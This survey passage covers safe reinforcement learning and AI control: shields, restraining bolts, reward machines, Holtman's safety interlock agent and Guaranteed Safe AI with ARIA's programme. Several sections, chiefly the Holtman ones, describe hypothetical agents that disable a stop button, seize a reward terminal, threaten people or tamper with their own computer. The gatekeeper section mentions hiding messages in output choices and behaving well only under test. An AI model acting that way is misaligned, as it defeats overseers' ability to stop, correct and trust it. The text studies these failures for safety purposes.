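*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the machine safe forever. When the agent proposes an action, a Gaussian process predicts where the machine would go if it took that action and then followed the backup for N steps. The prediction is a series of regions that reflect the model's uncertainty. If all of them avoid danger and the last lies inside the backup's safe region, the shield allows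 the action. Otherwise the backup takes over. The agent also practises without a shield inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm.

The table compares this shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods designed to keep violations low on average. Each cell gives the reward and the share of safe runs at the end of training.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
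|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a set speed | 30.7; 100% | 152.0; 98% | 171.0; 81% |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall behind | 91.3; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% | 73.2; 88% |
| Steer round an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9; 100% | 15.3; 94% | 34.2; 0% |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 98% | 624; 0% |

The shielded agent was perfectly safe by the end of training in all ten tasks that Goodall tried, though the other methods had no backup controller. But the figures leave out early training, when the Gaussian process was still inaccurate and the shield let some violations through. The proof covers only a model whose stated uncertainty is already reliable.

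Another weakness appeared with the hopping robot, whose backup controller worked only near a standing position. The shield therefore intervened at every step, and the agent never controlled the robot. The robot earned all 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward.

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, learns the backup policy too. One policy pursues the reward, while the backup learns only to avoid violations. The shield switches to the backup when the proposed action's risk exceeds the limit for that step. RECREG can use exact probabilities, probabilities estimated from counts, or a directly learned estimate of risk, which requires no environment model.

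With exact probabilities, this shield scored higher than the violation-budget shield in all four tasks on which Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. For example, it scored 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs, and −21.4 against −26.0 on a media buffer. Both shields kept to their safety limits, allowing for measurement error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in scores to the budget declarations, which make the agent harder to train under the violation-budget shield.

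The guarantee is much weaker when RECREG has to learn the probabilities. The number of times it must try every action in every state grows with (H/ε)² × S, where H is how many steps ahead it checks, ε is slightly below the risk limit per step, and S is the number of states. For a small task with 100 states, ten steps of lookahead and a limit of 0.05% per step, this comes to about 40 billion visits, not counting a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. RECREG did far better than this in the experiments, where both learning versions reached the required safety in nearly all tasks by the last 100 episodes of training. Most of the exceptions had larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with a neural world model for the Atari game *Seaquest*, where it broke the rules less often and scored higher than comparable methods. The guarantee for this version assumes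 that the neural model is accurate.

### A proposal to do everything in one loop

In each of these methods, people decide in advance what the control may learn, such as the size of a disturbance or the probabilities in a fixed list of states. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes removing that restriction. The paper, which appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

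Delgrange imagines an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse. As the agent learns to predict what will happen, it builds a simplified model that a verifier can check against a formal rule, such as "deliver eventually and never collide". The agent keeps estimating how far this model departs from the real warehouse. It may find a promising shortcut that the model predicts is safe only because the agent has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier would mark this route as uncertified until the agent had better evidence.

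When something new happens, such as a corridor becoming blocked, a language model would write a new environment model as a short program in PRISM, the modelling language TempestPy also uses. The verifier would check the program against the rule and return any counterexample. The language model would then revise the program, and the agent would try out the resulting policy and collect more data.

Parts of this proposal already exist, including PRISM's verifiers and methods for estimating how far a simplified model departs from the original. But Delgrange notes that current estimates of that gap are conservative and often assume the agent has already explored everywhere. The gap is central to the proposal because verifying that a program satisfies a rule doesn't show that the program describes the warehouse, which only data from the warehouse can do. The language model may also revise the rule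 itself, so a successful check could mean only that its program and its rule agree with each other.

### Who collects the first data?

Learning the environment model from unshielded experience can cause the harm the shield is meant to prevent. In the worked example, sampling the action 1,000 times would put the agent in the bad state about 100 times. About 30 of those visits would end in a violation, even if the agent then behaved as safely as possible. The shield would correctly allow the action only after this sampling.

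The robust shield's experiments avoided this by using a simulator. This works well if the simulator has the right probabilities, but someone must first obtain them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also allows data from previous runs of the system, which leaves open how anyone kept those runs safe.

Another common answer is a backup controller, but *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) points out that it is often unclear how to find one. Goodall derived the hopping robot's backup from a simplified version of the simulator's equations, so the control already had some information about the dynamics it was supposed to learn.

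A control can sometimes learn about its environment from data on people who have already taken the risks. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, used recordings of human drivers to check a self-driving car's lane changes. Their method learns only as much about the other drivers as the safety proof requires. Suppose two cars are each 30 metres from a crossing that is 10 metres wide, and the self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s. It will clear the crossing in 4 seconds, so the proof requires only a guarantee that the other car stays below 7.5 m/s.

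The method starts with a loose bound on what other drivers do and searches for behaviour within it that would cause a crash. It then tightens the bound to exclude such behaviour, but must keep everything real drivers did in the recordings. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data, new behaviour is unlikely to fall outside the bound if it comes from the same distribution as the recordings. Drivers in another city, or drivers who have learned that self-driving cars always give way, may not meet that condition.

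The quadrotor experiments offer the most practical answer. Before the first flight, Fisac and colleagues measured the thrust by running the motors with the quadrotor on a scale. This gave them a rough model, and a cautious limit on the disturbance gave them a small region where the quadrotor could safely start flying. They then used data from that region to enlarge it, and repeated the process.

Expanding in small steps works if conditions change gradually, so that measurements in one place help predict conditions in the next. It doesn't help with hazards that appear without warning. For example, no amount of driving on dry roads will show how well a car brakes on ice.

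## Building the control into the agent's goals and planning model

The controls described so far act on what the agent does and mostly leave its reward unchanged. In Hunt and colleagues' clean-up task, for example, the guard blocked crashes that would have earned the agent more reward, but it did not reduce the reward for crashing. If the guard's camera had failed to recognise one kind of obstacle, the agent could still have earned more reward by crashing into that kind. Learning algorithms search for whatever earns the most reward, so they tend to find such gaps.

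Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, raises a related worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Any goal people give such a system, whether written by hand or taught by example, will probably be slightly wrong, and a powerful agent might do great harm while achieving it perfectly.

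Some researchers want to change the agent's goals or planning model so that the agent gains nothing by working against the control.

### Paying the agent to follow a rule

In *Star Wars*, owners fit their droids with "restraining bolts" to limit what they do. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use the name for a device that pays a learning agent extra reward for following a rule. An outside authority writes the rule, and the agent and the authority may observe quite different features of the same world. The bolt works as follows:

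1. The authority writes the rule about its own features, in a version of LTL for finite sequences.
2. A program turns the rule into an automaton, much as for a shield.
3. At each step, the bolt's sensors read the authority's features and the automaton moves to its next state.
4. The bolt tells the agent which state the automaton is in, and pays a reward if that state means that the agent has satisfied the rule.
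5. The agent learns in the usual way, treating the automaton's state as one more feature of its surroundings.

The agent never receives the rule or the authority's features, but it needs the automaton's state to behave differently at different stages of the rule. Unlike a shield, the bolt needs no model of the environment, because it only evaluates what has already happened.

In one of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It has information about its own position and the locations of the items and the guests. It earns a reward for each delivery, so without the restraining bolt it learns to take one item to any guest by the shortest path. The authority requires that every guest get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. To check this, the bolt needs each guest's identity and age, and a record of what each has received.

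With two guests, the automaton needs 16 states, because each guest may have had nothing, a drink, a snack or both. It also needs a failure state for a second drink, a second snack or alcohol for a minor. Suppose the robot takes wine to the adult. The automaton moves from "nobody served" to "adult has a drink", and the robot receives the new state only as a number. If the robot then takes the adult another drink, the automaton enters the failure state, the training episode ends and the robot does not receive the bolt's reward. After enough episodes, the robot learns which deliveries to make for each number.

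In the simulation, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly in about a minute. De Giacomo and colleagues tried several other tasks:

| Task | Rule | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, with a paddle that moves and fires | clear the columns of bricks from left to right | 5 minutes |
| *Breakout*, with a paddle that only moves | the same | 1 hour |
| Robot on a 5 × 7 grid, moving in any direction | visit two cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order | 3 minutes |
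| The same grid, with a robot that has to turn | visit all three cells of each colour, in order | 1 hour |
| Party | as above | 3 minutes |

Each time limit was chosen so that training would always find a policy that followed the rule. The results therefore show that agents can learn from a bolt and that one bolt works for agents with different abilities, but not how often training would fail under a fixed limit.

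De Giacomo and colleagues also prove that an agent can find the policy with the highest total reward by learning only from its own features and the automaton's state. But the proof assumes that these are enough to predict what follows each action. At the simulated party, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn that taking wine to one of them led to failure. If the minor sat somewhere different each evening, the robot's observations at the start would still be the same, so it could not learn who may have wine. It could still keep this rule by serving everyone soft drinks, but other rules may have no such workaround.

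### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use almost the same device to speed up learning. They argue that since somebody has to program the reward anyway, the agent may as well have access to its structure. A *reward machine* is an automaton whose states determine which rewards apply. Reaching a final state, if there is one, ends the task.

In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the task ends with a reward of 1. In either state, breaking a decoration ends the task with no reward. The agent learns over pairs of position and machine state, as it does with a bolt.

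The extra speed comes from reusing experience. Suppose the robot enters the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that it can't get coffee there. A learner with the machine can also calculate what the same step would have earned in state 1, so it learns the way to the office for later. In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had to go back and forth between two points. It completed about nine laps per episode with this method, while a standard algorithm given only the machine's current state did no better than random movement, even after 30 million steps.

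A reward machine usually describes the agent's own task, while a restraining bolt adds someone else's rule to a task the agent already has. Neither prevents the agent from taking any action. For example, a coffee robot that has not yet learned to deliver earns no reward whether or not it breaks decorations, so it has no reason to avoid them.

Attempts to help such a learner can make this worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues tried a form of reward shaping that adds rewards for progress without changing the best policy. In the coffee task, the robot received an added reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it had the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards. This happens because the method must give all final states the same value, including the bad ones. Breaking a decoration is still not the best policy, since it earns 0.9 in total, while delivering the coffee in ten steps earns 0.9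 + 0.9⁹, or about 1.29. But the agent has to learn this, and until it does, it gets an immediate reward for doing damage.

Both devices also rely on detecting events correctly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods for learning reward machines from experience assume perfect detection. Its method keeps a probability for each machine state. In a worked example, a robot that receives a strong signal from its coffee sensor still assigns only a 65% probability to having reached the coffee. Agents that used this method performed about as well as agents with a hand-written machine. That is encouraging for the task reward, but a rule against serving alcohol to minors would still depend on how well the sensors can judge age.

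### Why the agent conforms only "as much as possible"

De Giacomo and colleagues state that the bolt does not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule, during training or afterwards. They note that the rule may even require something the agent cannot do. To check that a trained policy follows the rule, engineers would have to model how the agent's actions affect the authority's features, and the bolt was meant to make that modeling unnecessary.

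Even when the agent can follow the rule, it may earn more by breaking it. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that, to set the payment, the authority needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards. This may not be enough when violations happen by chance. For the can robot from the first section, always searching earns 0.133 more per period than recharging on a low battery, but runs the battery flat in 4% of periods. To make recharging the better policy, the bolt's fine for each flat battery would have to be at least 0.133 / 0.04, or about 3.3, on top of the existing penalty of 3. If a better battery failed in only one low-battery search in 1,000, the fine would have to be about 330, even though the robot's ordinary rewards would be the same.

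Rewarding compliance can also lead an agent to put off its job. A rule such as "if pedestrians are present, stop" is satisfied whenever no pedestrians are present, so a robot could collect the reward by staying on an empty street. Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* explains that in some scenarios, an agent will either ignore the rule or procrastinate in this way, whatever the size of the reward. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore changes the bolt to penalize violations instead.

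Designers still had to find the right fines by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) provides an algorithm that calculates them. The algorithm treats each rule as a separate objective with its own priority. A proof guarantees that the best policy minimizes violations in order of priority, but the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that is still learning.

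The algorithm works only for fairly small tasks. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, apply bolts to neural networks that play Pac-Man, and search for suitable fines by trying many combinations. They also found that under a strict order of priority, an agent that can never completely avoid breaking the most important rule may ignore its task and every other rule to reduce that risk a little further. They therefore let a large improvement on a lesser rule outweigh a slight deterioration on a more important one.

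### Changing the world the agent plans on

Whereas a bolt changes the agent's reward, Holtman's *counterfactual planning* changes the model the agent uses to plan how to earn it. He describes such an agent with two diagrams, one for each of two "worlds".

The *learning world* is the agent's actual environment, together with a record of what has happened there. Each entry gives a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. A learning program turns the record into an estimate L of how likely each next state is after each action.

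The *planning world* is a simulation inside the agent's computer. It starts from the present state, uses L to predict what follows each action, and adds up the rewards. The agent finds the policy with the highest total reward in this simulation and takes that policy's first action in the real world. At the next step, it builds a new planning world from the longer record.

For Holtman's ordinary planner, the "factual planning agent", the planning world is as accurate as the learning program can make it. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

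U = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward t steps ahead and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. For a *counterfactual* planner, the designers deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one.

The simplest such agent is the *short-horizon planner*. Its planning world ends after N steps, although the agent keeps acting indefinitely. It therefore never starts a plan whose rewards come only after more than N steps, such as building up new capabilities. Holtman argues that this makes its actions easier to interpret, and that mistakes in the reward for distant events have no immediate effect on safety. If people ever had to fight the agent, they could also exploit its short-sightedness.

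A short planning horizon can make an agent perform worse, as the can robot shows. Suppose the penalty for a rescue is 30, so that searching on a low battery is a bad idea. If the robot plans one step ahead, it compares a reward of 1 for waiting with 0 for recharging, so it waits. It makes the same comparison at every later step and never recharges. With a horizon of three steps, recharging and then searching yields 3.8 in total, while waiting yields 3, so the robot recharges. The designers must choose a horizon long enough for the task but too short for dangerous plans, and for a difficult task there may be no such horizon.

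### The safety interlock agent

Switching off an ordinary planner stops it from earning more reward, so if its planning world includes the stop button and its effect, the best plan may be to disable the button first. Holtman's *safety interlock agent* avoids this by leaving the button's effect out of the planning world.

In the real world, the agent has a mode, "go" or "stop". In "go", it takes the best action according to the planning world. In "stop", it does nothing. The mode changes to "stop", and stays there, as soon as any of the following happens:

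- Somebody presses the stop button.
- The agent has run for more than a set number of steps.
- U, the total reward the agent expects in its planning world, exceeds a set limit.

The time limit covers cases in which people can no longer press the button. The third condition limits the agent's power, meaning its ability to achieve its goals. It is intended to stop the agent if its abilities suddenly grow faster than people can follow.

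The planning world is the same as the ordinary planner's and contains no modes. It still includes the button, and the simulation may predict that somebody will press it. But pressing the button doesn't stop the simulated agent, and neither do the time and power limits.

Suppose a factory robot can make 10 paperclips per step for 100 steps, and the learned model predicts that somebody will press the button after step 20. Disabling the button would take the robot one step. The table shows each plan's expected paperclip output.

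| Planning world | Leave the button alone | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| The button stops the robot | 200 | 990 |
| The button has no effect | 1,000 | 990 |

Disabling the button is by far the better plan in the first planning world, but it wastes a step in the second. The safety interlock agent uses the second, so it leaves the button alone. When somebody presses the button, the real robot stops after 200 paperclips.

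One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the interlocks reduce its reward and remove them. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the simulated agent maximises the reward, and nothing can stop that agent. While its mode is "go", the real agent copies the simulated agent's actions. The agent can know that the button exists without this affecting its choice.

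The reply is convincing for an agent that really has this structure. But such an agent also doesn't prepare to be stopped. A robot carrying a heavy load has no reason to put it down when somebody walks towards the button, since its plan assumes that it will keep running. Holtman suggests that a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead of doing nothing.

### Correcting the reward while the agent runs

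Holtman expects people to get the reward wrong at first, so he also describes an agent with a terminal through which they can replace the reward. The danger is that the agent could use the terminal itself. Suppose it currently gets one point per paperclip, and can either make 10 paperclips now or use the terminal to give itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. An ordinary planner would choose the terminal, and would fight people for control of it even with a 1% chance of winning.

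In the altered planning world, the current reward applies to every future step, whatever anyone later enters at the terminal. Taking over the terminal therefore earns nothing now and doesn't change the reward later, so making paperclips is the better choice. In the real world, people can still replace the reward, and the agent plans with the new one from then on.

The false planning world can have odd effects. The simulated people in it have a terminal that doesn't work, so they can't correct the simulated agent. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work on a closely related agent, they attacked the simulated agent for this reason, and the attacks affected the real agent's behaviour in complicated ways.

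### How the design can still fail

Holtman claims only to have removed the *direct* incentive to protect the agent from being stopped. In the paperclip example, leaving the button alone was better by just 10 paperclips. If the robot could make 15 paperclips from the metal in the button, it would take the button apart, even with no interest in whether the button worked. Holtman discusses this problem for the input terminal and proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and providing scrap metal nearby that is easier to get.

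Threats create a more serious *indirect* incentive to block the stop button. An agent might calculate that it could make more paperclips by threatening to kill people unless they helped. The simulated people in its planning world behave like real ones, so they would probably run for the button instead of obeying. The threat works better if the agent blocks access to the button first. This may become the best plan if the agent has a good chance of doing so before people reach the button, but it is not worth trying if they always get there first.

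The power limit may then stop the agent before it takes the first step, because a plan that puts everyone to work on paperclips has a very high expected reward. But this depends on where the designers set the limit and on the agent's own prediction. An agent that underestimated how well a threat would work could stay below the limit.

Learning errors can bring back even the direct incentive. If the learned model wrongly predicted that pressing the button would also destroy the factory, the agent would have a reason to protect the button. Holtman describes a subtler error, in which the learned model includes the agent's own computer and predicts the robot's movements from what that computer does rather than from the action the planner is considering. Such a model could predict that the robot stops when somebody presses the button, even though the designers left this effect out.

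The record may not be enough to correct this error. The planning world has to predict what would happen if the agent kept working after somebody pressed the button, but the real agent does nothing after a press, so the record contains no such case. Holtman acknowledges the same difficulty for a related design, a question-answering system that plans as if nobody will ever see its answer. One solution in earlier work was to hide some answers at random, which provides the missing data. Letting a robot occasionally ignore its stop button would defeat the button's purpose, so its designers would have to get the data another way, such as from a simulator.

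An exploring agent sometimes takes random actions, so it can also damage an interlock by accident. The altered planning world does not affect these random actions.

A planner might also tamper with the agent's computer, which contains the interlocks, to enter a high paperclip count directly. Holtman proposes to cap the reward, so that no plan can receive more than a total of B, and to surround the computer with alarm sensors. If the penalty for a detected break-in is 200 × B, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection is not worth trying, because it gains at most B and its expected penalty is 0.01 × 200 × B, or 2B. This works only if the model's estimate of the chance of detection is about right.

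The agent might build a second agent to help with its task, and it would have no reason to give this helper a stop button. Holtman calls this problem unsolved. The power limit covers what the two agents can achieve together, so it may stop the first agent before it finishes building the helper. But if the limit takes effect only after the helper has started, the first agent stops and the helper carries on.

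Holtman concludes that nobody can prove the remaining risk is zero in a complex environment. He recommends several independent safety mechanisms and layers of human oversight, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once. The safety interlock agent still depends on an outside control, because the mode that replaces its actions stops it. The altered planning world only gives the agent less reason to interfere with that control.

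### Agents without a separate planner

All of this assumes that designers can access the planning world. Holtman notes that his agents are all model-based and that engineers could build them by modifying existing model-based systems. The designers write the overall structure by hand, including where the modes go, and the learning program fills in only the predictions, so the designers don't have to search a neural network for whatever represents "being switched off".

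Many modern agents have no such structure. A single neural network takes in observations and produces actions, and any planning happens inside it, so designers have no separate planning world from which to leave out the stop button. Holtman suggests that one could, in theory, train a model-free agent to copy a counterfactual planner by rewarding it whenever it takes the planner's action, but warns that training might take impractically long. He considers the safety interlock agent much easier to adapt, but doesn't give a procedure. Even if an agent behaved correctly in training, its designers could not use a diagram to show that it had no incentive to protect itself. Interruptions during training can also change what such an agent learns.

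Holtman's paper supports the design with definitions and arguments but reports no tests on learned agents, with or without a separate planner. It attracted little discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, where the overview of Holtman's series *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) has no comments and the post on interlocks has four.

Some learned agents come closer to what the design needs. The *Seaquest* agent of Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, used a neural world model that was separate from its policy. Designers could train such an agent in simulated episodes where pressing the stop button has no effect. They would then have to test whether the trained policy leaves the button alone, even when disabling it would be easy and bring some other advantage.

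## One gatekeeper for highly capable AI

Holtman could leave the stop button out of an agent's plans because his agents plan in a separate model that designers can edit. Many of today's most capable systems are large neural networks without a separate planning model to edit, so their developers rely mainly on tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests are not enough for an AI that could do serious harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got past its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI might also behave well during a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

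The 17 authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better structural theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues' theory would describe the AI's surroundings but treat the AI itself as a black box. A gatekeeper would let an output take effect only after a proof that its consequences are acceptable. A shield does the same on a smaller scale for a drone or a water tank.

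### A model, a rule and a proof

Suppose an AI schedules the power stations of a small grid for the next hour. The gatekeeper needs an environment model (Dalrymple and colleagues call it a world model) that predicts the effects of each schedule. The model might predict only that demand will stay between 800 and 950 megawatts, and that at most one station will fail, with a loss of no more than 100 megawatts. The gatekeeper also needs a specification, for example that supply must always cover demand.

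The *verifier* then looks for a proof that the schedule meets the specification in every case the model allows. A schedule with 1,060 megawatts available passes, because at least 960 would remain after a failure. A schedule with 1,040 megawatts does not, because a failure could leave only 940, which might be too little. The result does not depend on the AI's reasons for choosing a schedule.

The model can combine the two approaches used for shields. It can use probabilities where good data exist and just list the possibilities for things nobody can predict well, such as human behaviour.

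Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification for harm. In words, it requires that

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

This still needs a definition of "harm", and the comparison with doing nothing can also be misleading. If nobody ran the grid, everyone would lose power, so a blackout caused by an AI might not count as harm under the formula.

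Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. The developers can let an AI they do not trust search for the proof, because a correct checker will reject an invalid one.

A hostile AI might still hide a message in its choice between several valid schedules. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, discusses this in a reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If the AI must also prove that its solution is the only valid one, it can only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many tasks, including grid scheduling, have more than one acceptable solution, and for these Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

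Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each ranking.

| Part | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
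| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong enough only from level 8, where developers know how much a finite search has not covered. From level 9, developers have a proven limit on the probability of failure. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

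Even at level 10, the proof is only about the model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that passes has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of meeting the specification for n steps. With one-hour steps and ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 98% for a day and 0.02% for a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time, comparing the model with events as they happen, and keeping a backup controller ready. But renewing the approval each day does not reduce the risk over a year unless somebody also corrects the model.

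### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Engineers already use formal proofs for machines that have to work in the real world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

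A gatekeeper would have to cover the physical risks too. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that checks whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state.

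Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does. In his view, developers who use a gatekeeper no longer have to show that the AI is safe, but they have to show that the model matches reality, which may be just as hard. He would prefer them to study the specific threats directly.

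Ammann answers that a model can be right without being exact, like the water tank's model with its range of flows. Such a model also needs far less data about the initial state. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but a stand-in made of three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody has proved how much the stand-in's behavior can differ from that of real rubber. The robot is evidence that rough models can produce good performance, but not that they can support a guarantee.

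Dickson also writes that supporters mostly promise a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, replies that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Supporters therefore don't have to promise perfection, but developers still need a model good enough to support the stated probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This suggests that good predictions are possible, but a gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit, and the AI's predictions may be encoded in a network that nobody can read. The model must also cover every relevant effect of every plan the gatekeeper might approve, while the AI has to predict only the results of its own plan.

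The dispute is therefore about whether the model's limits can be both true and narrow enough to be useful. If engineers could say only that demand would stay below 2,000 megawatts, the limit would be true, but no schedule would pass unless the grid had twice as many power stations as it normally needs. One commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anybody could set such limits for human psychology. A chatbot's answer might reach anyone and lead to almost any action, so a verifier using a model that allowed for all of this would have little reason to approve any answer.

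### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable AI may find ways to score well on it while still doing harm. Dickson adds that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

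Ammann's main answer is to avoid a general definition. Engineers can write down which states a particular system must not enter, such as a collision or an overloaded power line. Or they can require only that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety after each step, as in the Simplex design. She points out that most other approaches to AI safety also have to state what people want, and that outsiders can at least read a formal rule and object to it. AI tools could help by searching for cases where the rule has surprising results.

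These answers work well for a grid or a car, but they narrow the proposal. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood tasks when they discuss feasibility, but about powerful general AI when they argue that the method is necessary. Tegmark, for example, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds. Ammann makes the more modest claim that the method could make some of the benefits of very capable systems available safely, and she does not expect it to deal with every risk from AI.

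Hatfield-Dodds also calls the proposal vaporware and asks for a demonstration.

### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to provide a gatekeeper for highly capable AI with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, described the plan in his 2024 thesis. Leading AI models would help experts write the environment model and the specification, and people would review every change. Another AI would search for proofs. Developers would then train a powerful model until it met the specification. If a failed proof attempt exposed a fault, they could turn it into new training data. The gatekeeper would therefore affect both what the AI learned and whether anyone could use it.

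Dalrymple wanted an AI with proven safety limits to outperform existing methods by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials. He also had a political aim, based on a simple game-theory model. Rival developers might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if doing so made unrestricted use safe within 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

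In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It explains on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that progress had disproved the original plan's assumption that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available.

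Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, and the £18 million now goes to tools that let many AI agents model and verify critical systems. People would check the specifications and assumptions, while a small trusted program would check the proofs.

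Eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, share £22 million. ARIA is also inviting more teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks what they build. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

An earlier American programme is a good precedent for this work. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the human labour that proofs of large systems required, which AI is well placed to reduce. Even Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, though he had doubts about modelling the world and stating what people want from it.

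ARIA did not cite a failed trial of a gatekeeper as a reason for the change. But it cancelled the work that would have tested the idea most directly, which was to train a powerful AI to meet a specification and put it in charge of a physical system. Software is also easier to verify than a physical system because a program is already a formal object. The new projects may therefore succeed without resolving the critics' objections. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe.

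### Formal rules for language-model agents

Smaller gatekeepers already exist for language-model agents, which run commands, edit files and use online services. A *policy engine* checks each of these actions against formal rules. The rules concern permissions and data, which are easier to define than harm, and the engine does not have to predict an action's effects on society.

One example is NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. A supervisor outside the agent's workspace checks its requests and can let it read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords out of the workspace.

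When a rule blocks the agent, the agent can propose a change to the policy, but a person makes the final decision. That person needs to know exactly what the new policy would allow, so NVIDIA's OpenShell includes a *policy prover*, which uses formal logic to verify the permissions a policy grants.

The standard way to check whether one set of permissions lies within another is to look for a counterexample. Suppose a company lets its agents read anything on a server but change nothing. An agent proposes a policy that would allow it every kind of request in the server's "reports" folder. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, receives this question:

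Is there a request that the proposed policy allows and the company's limit forbids?

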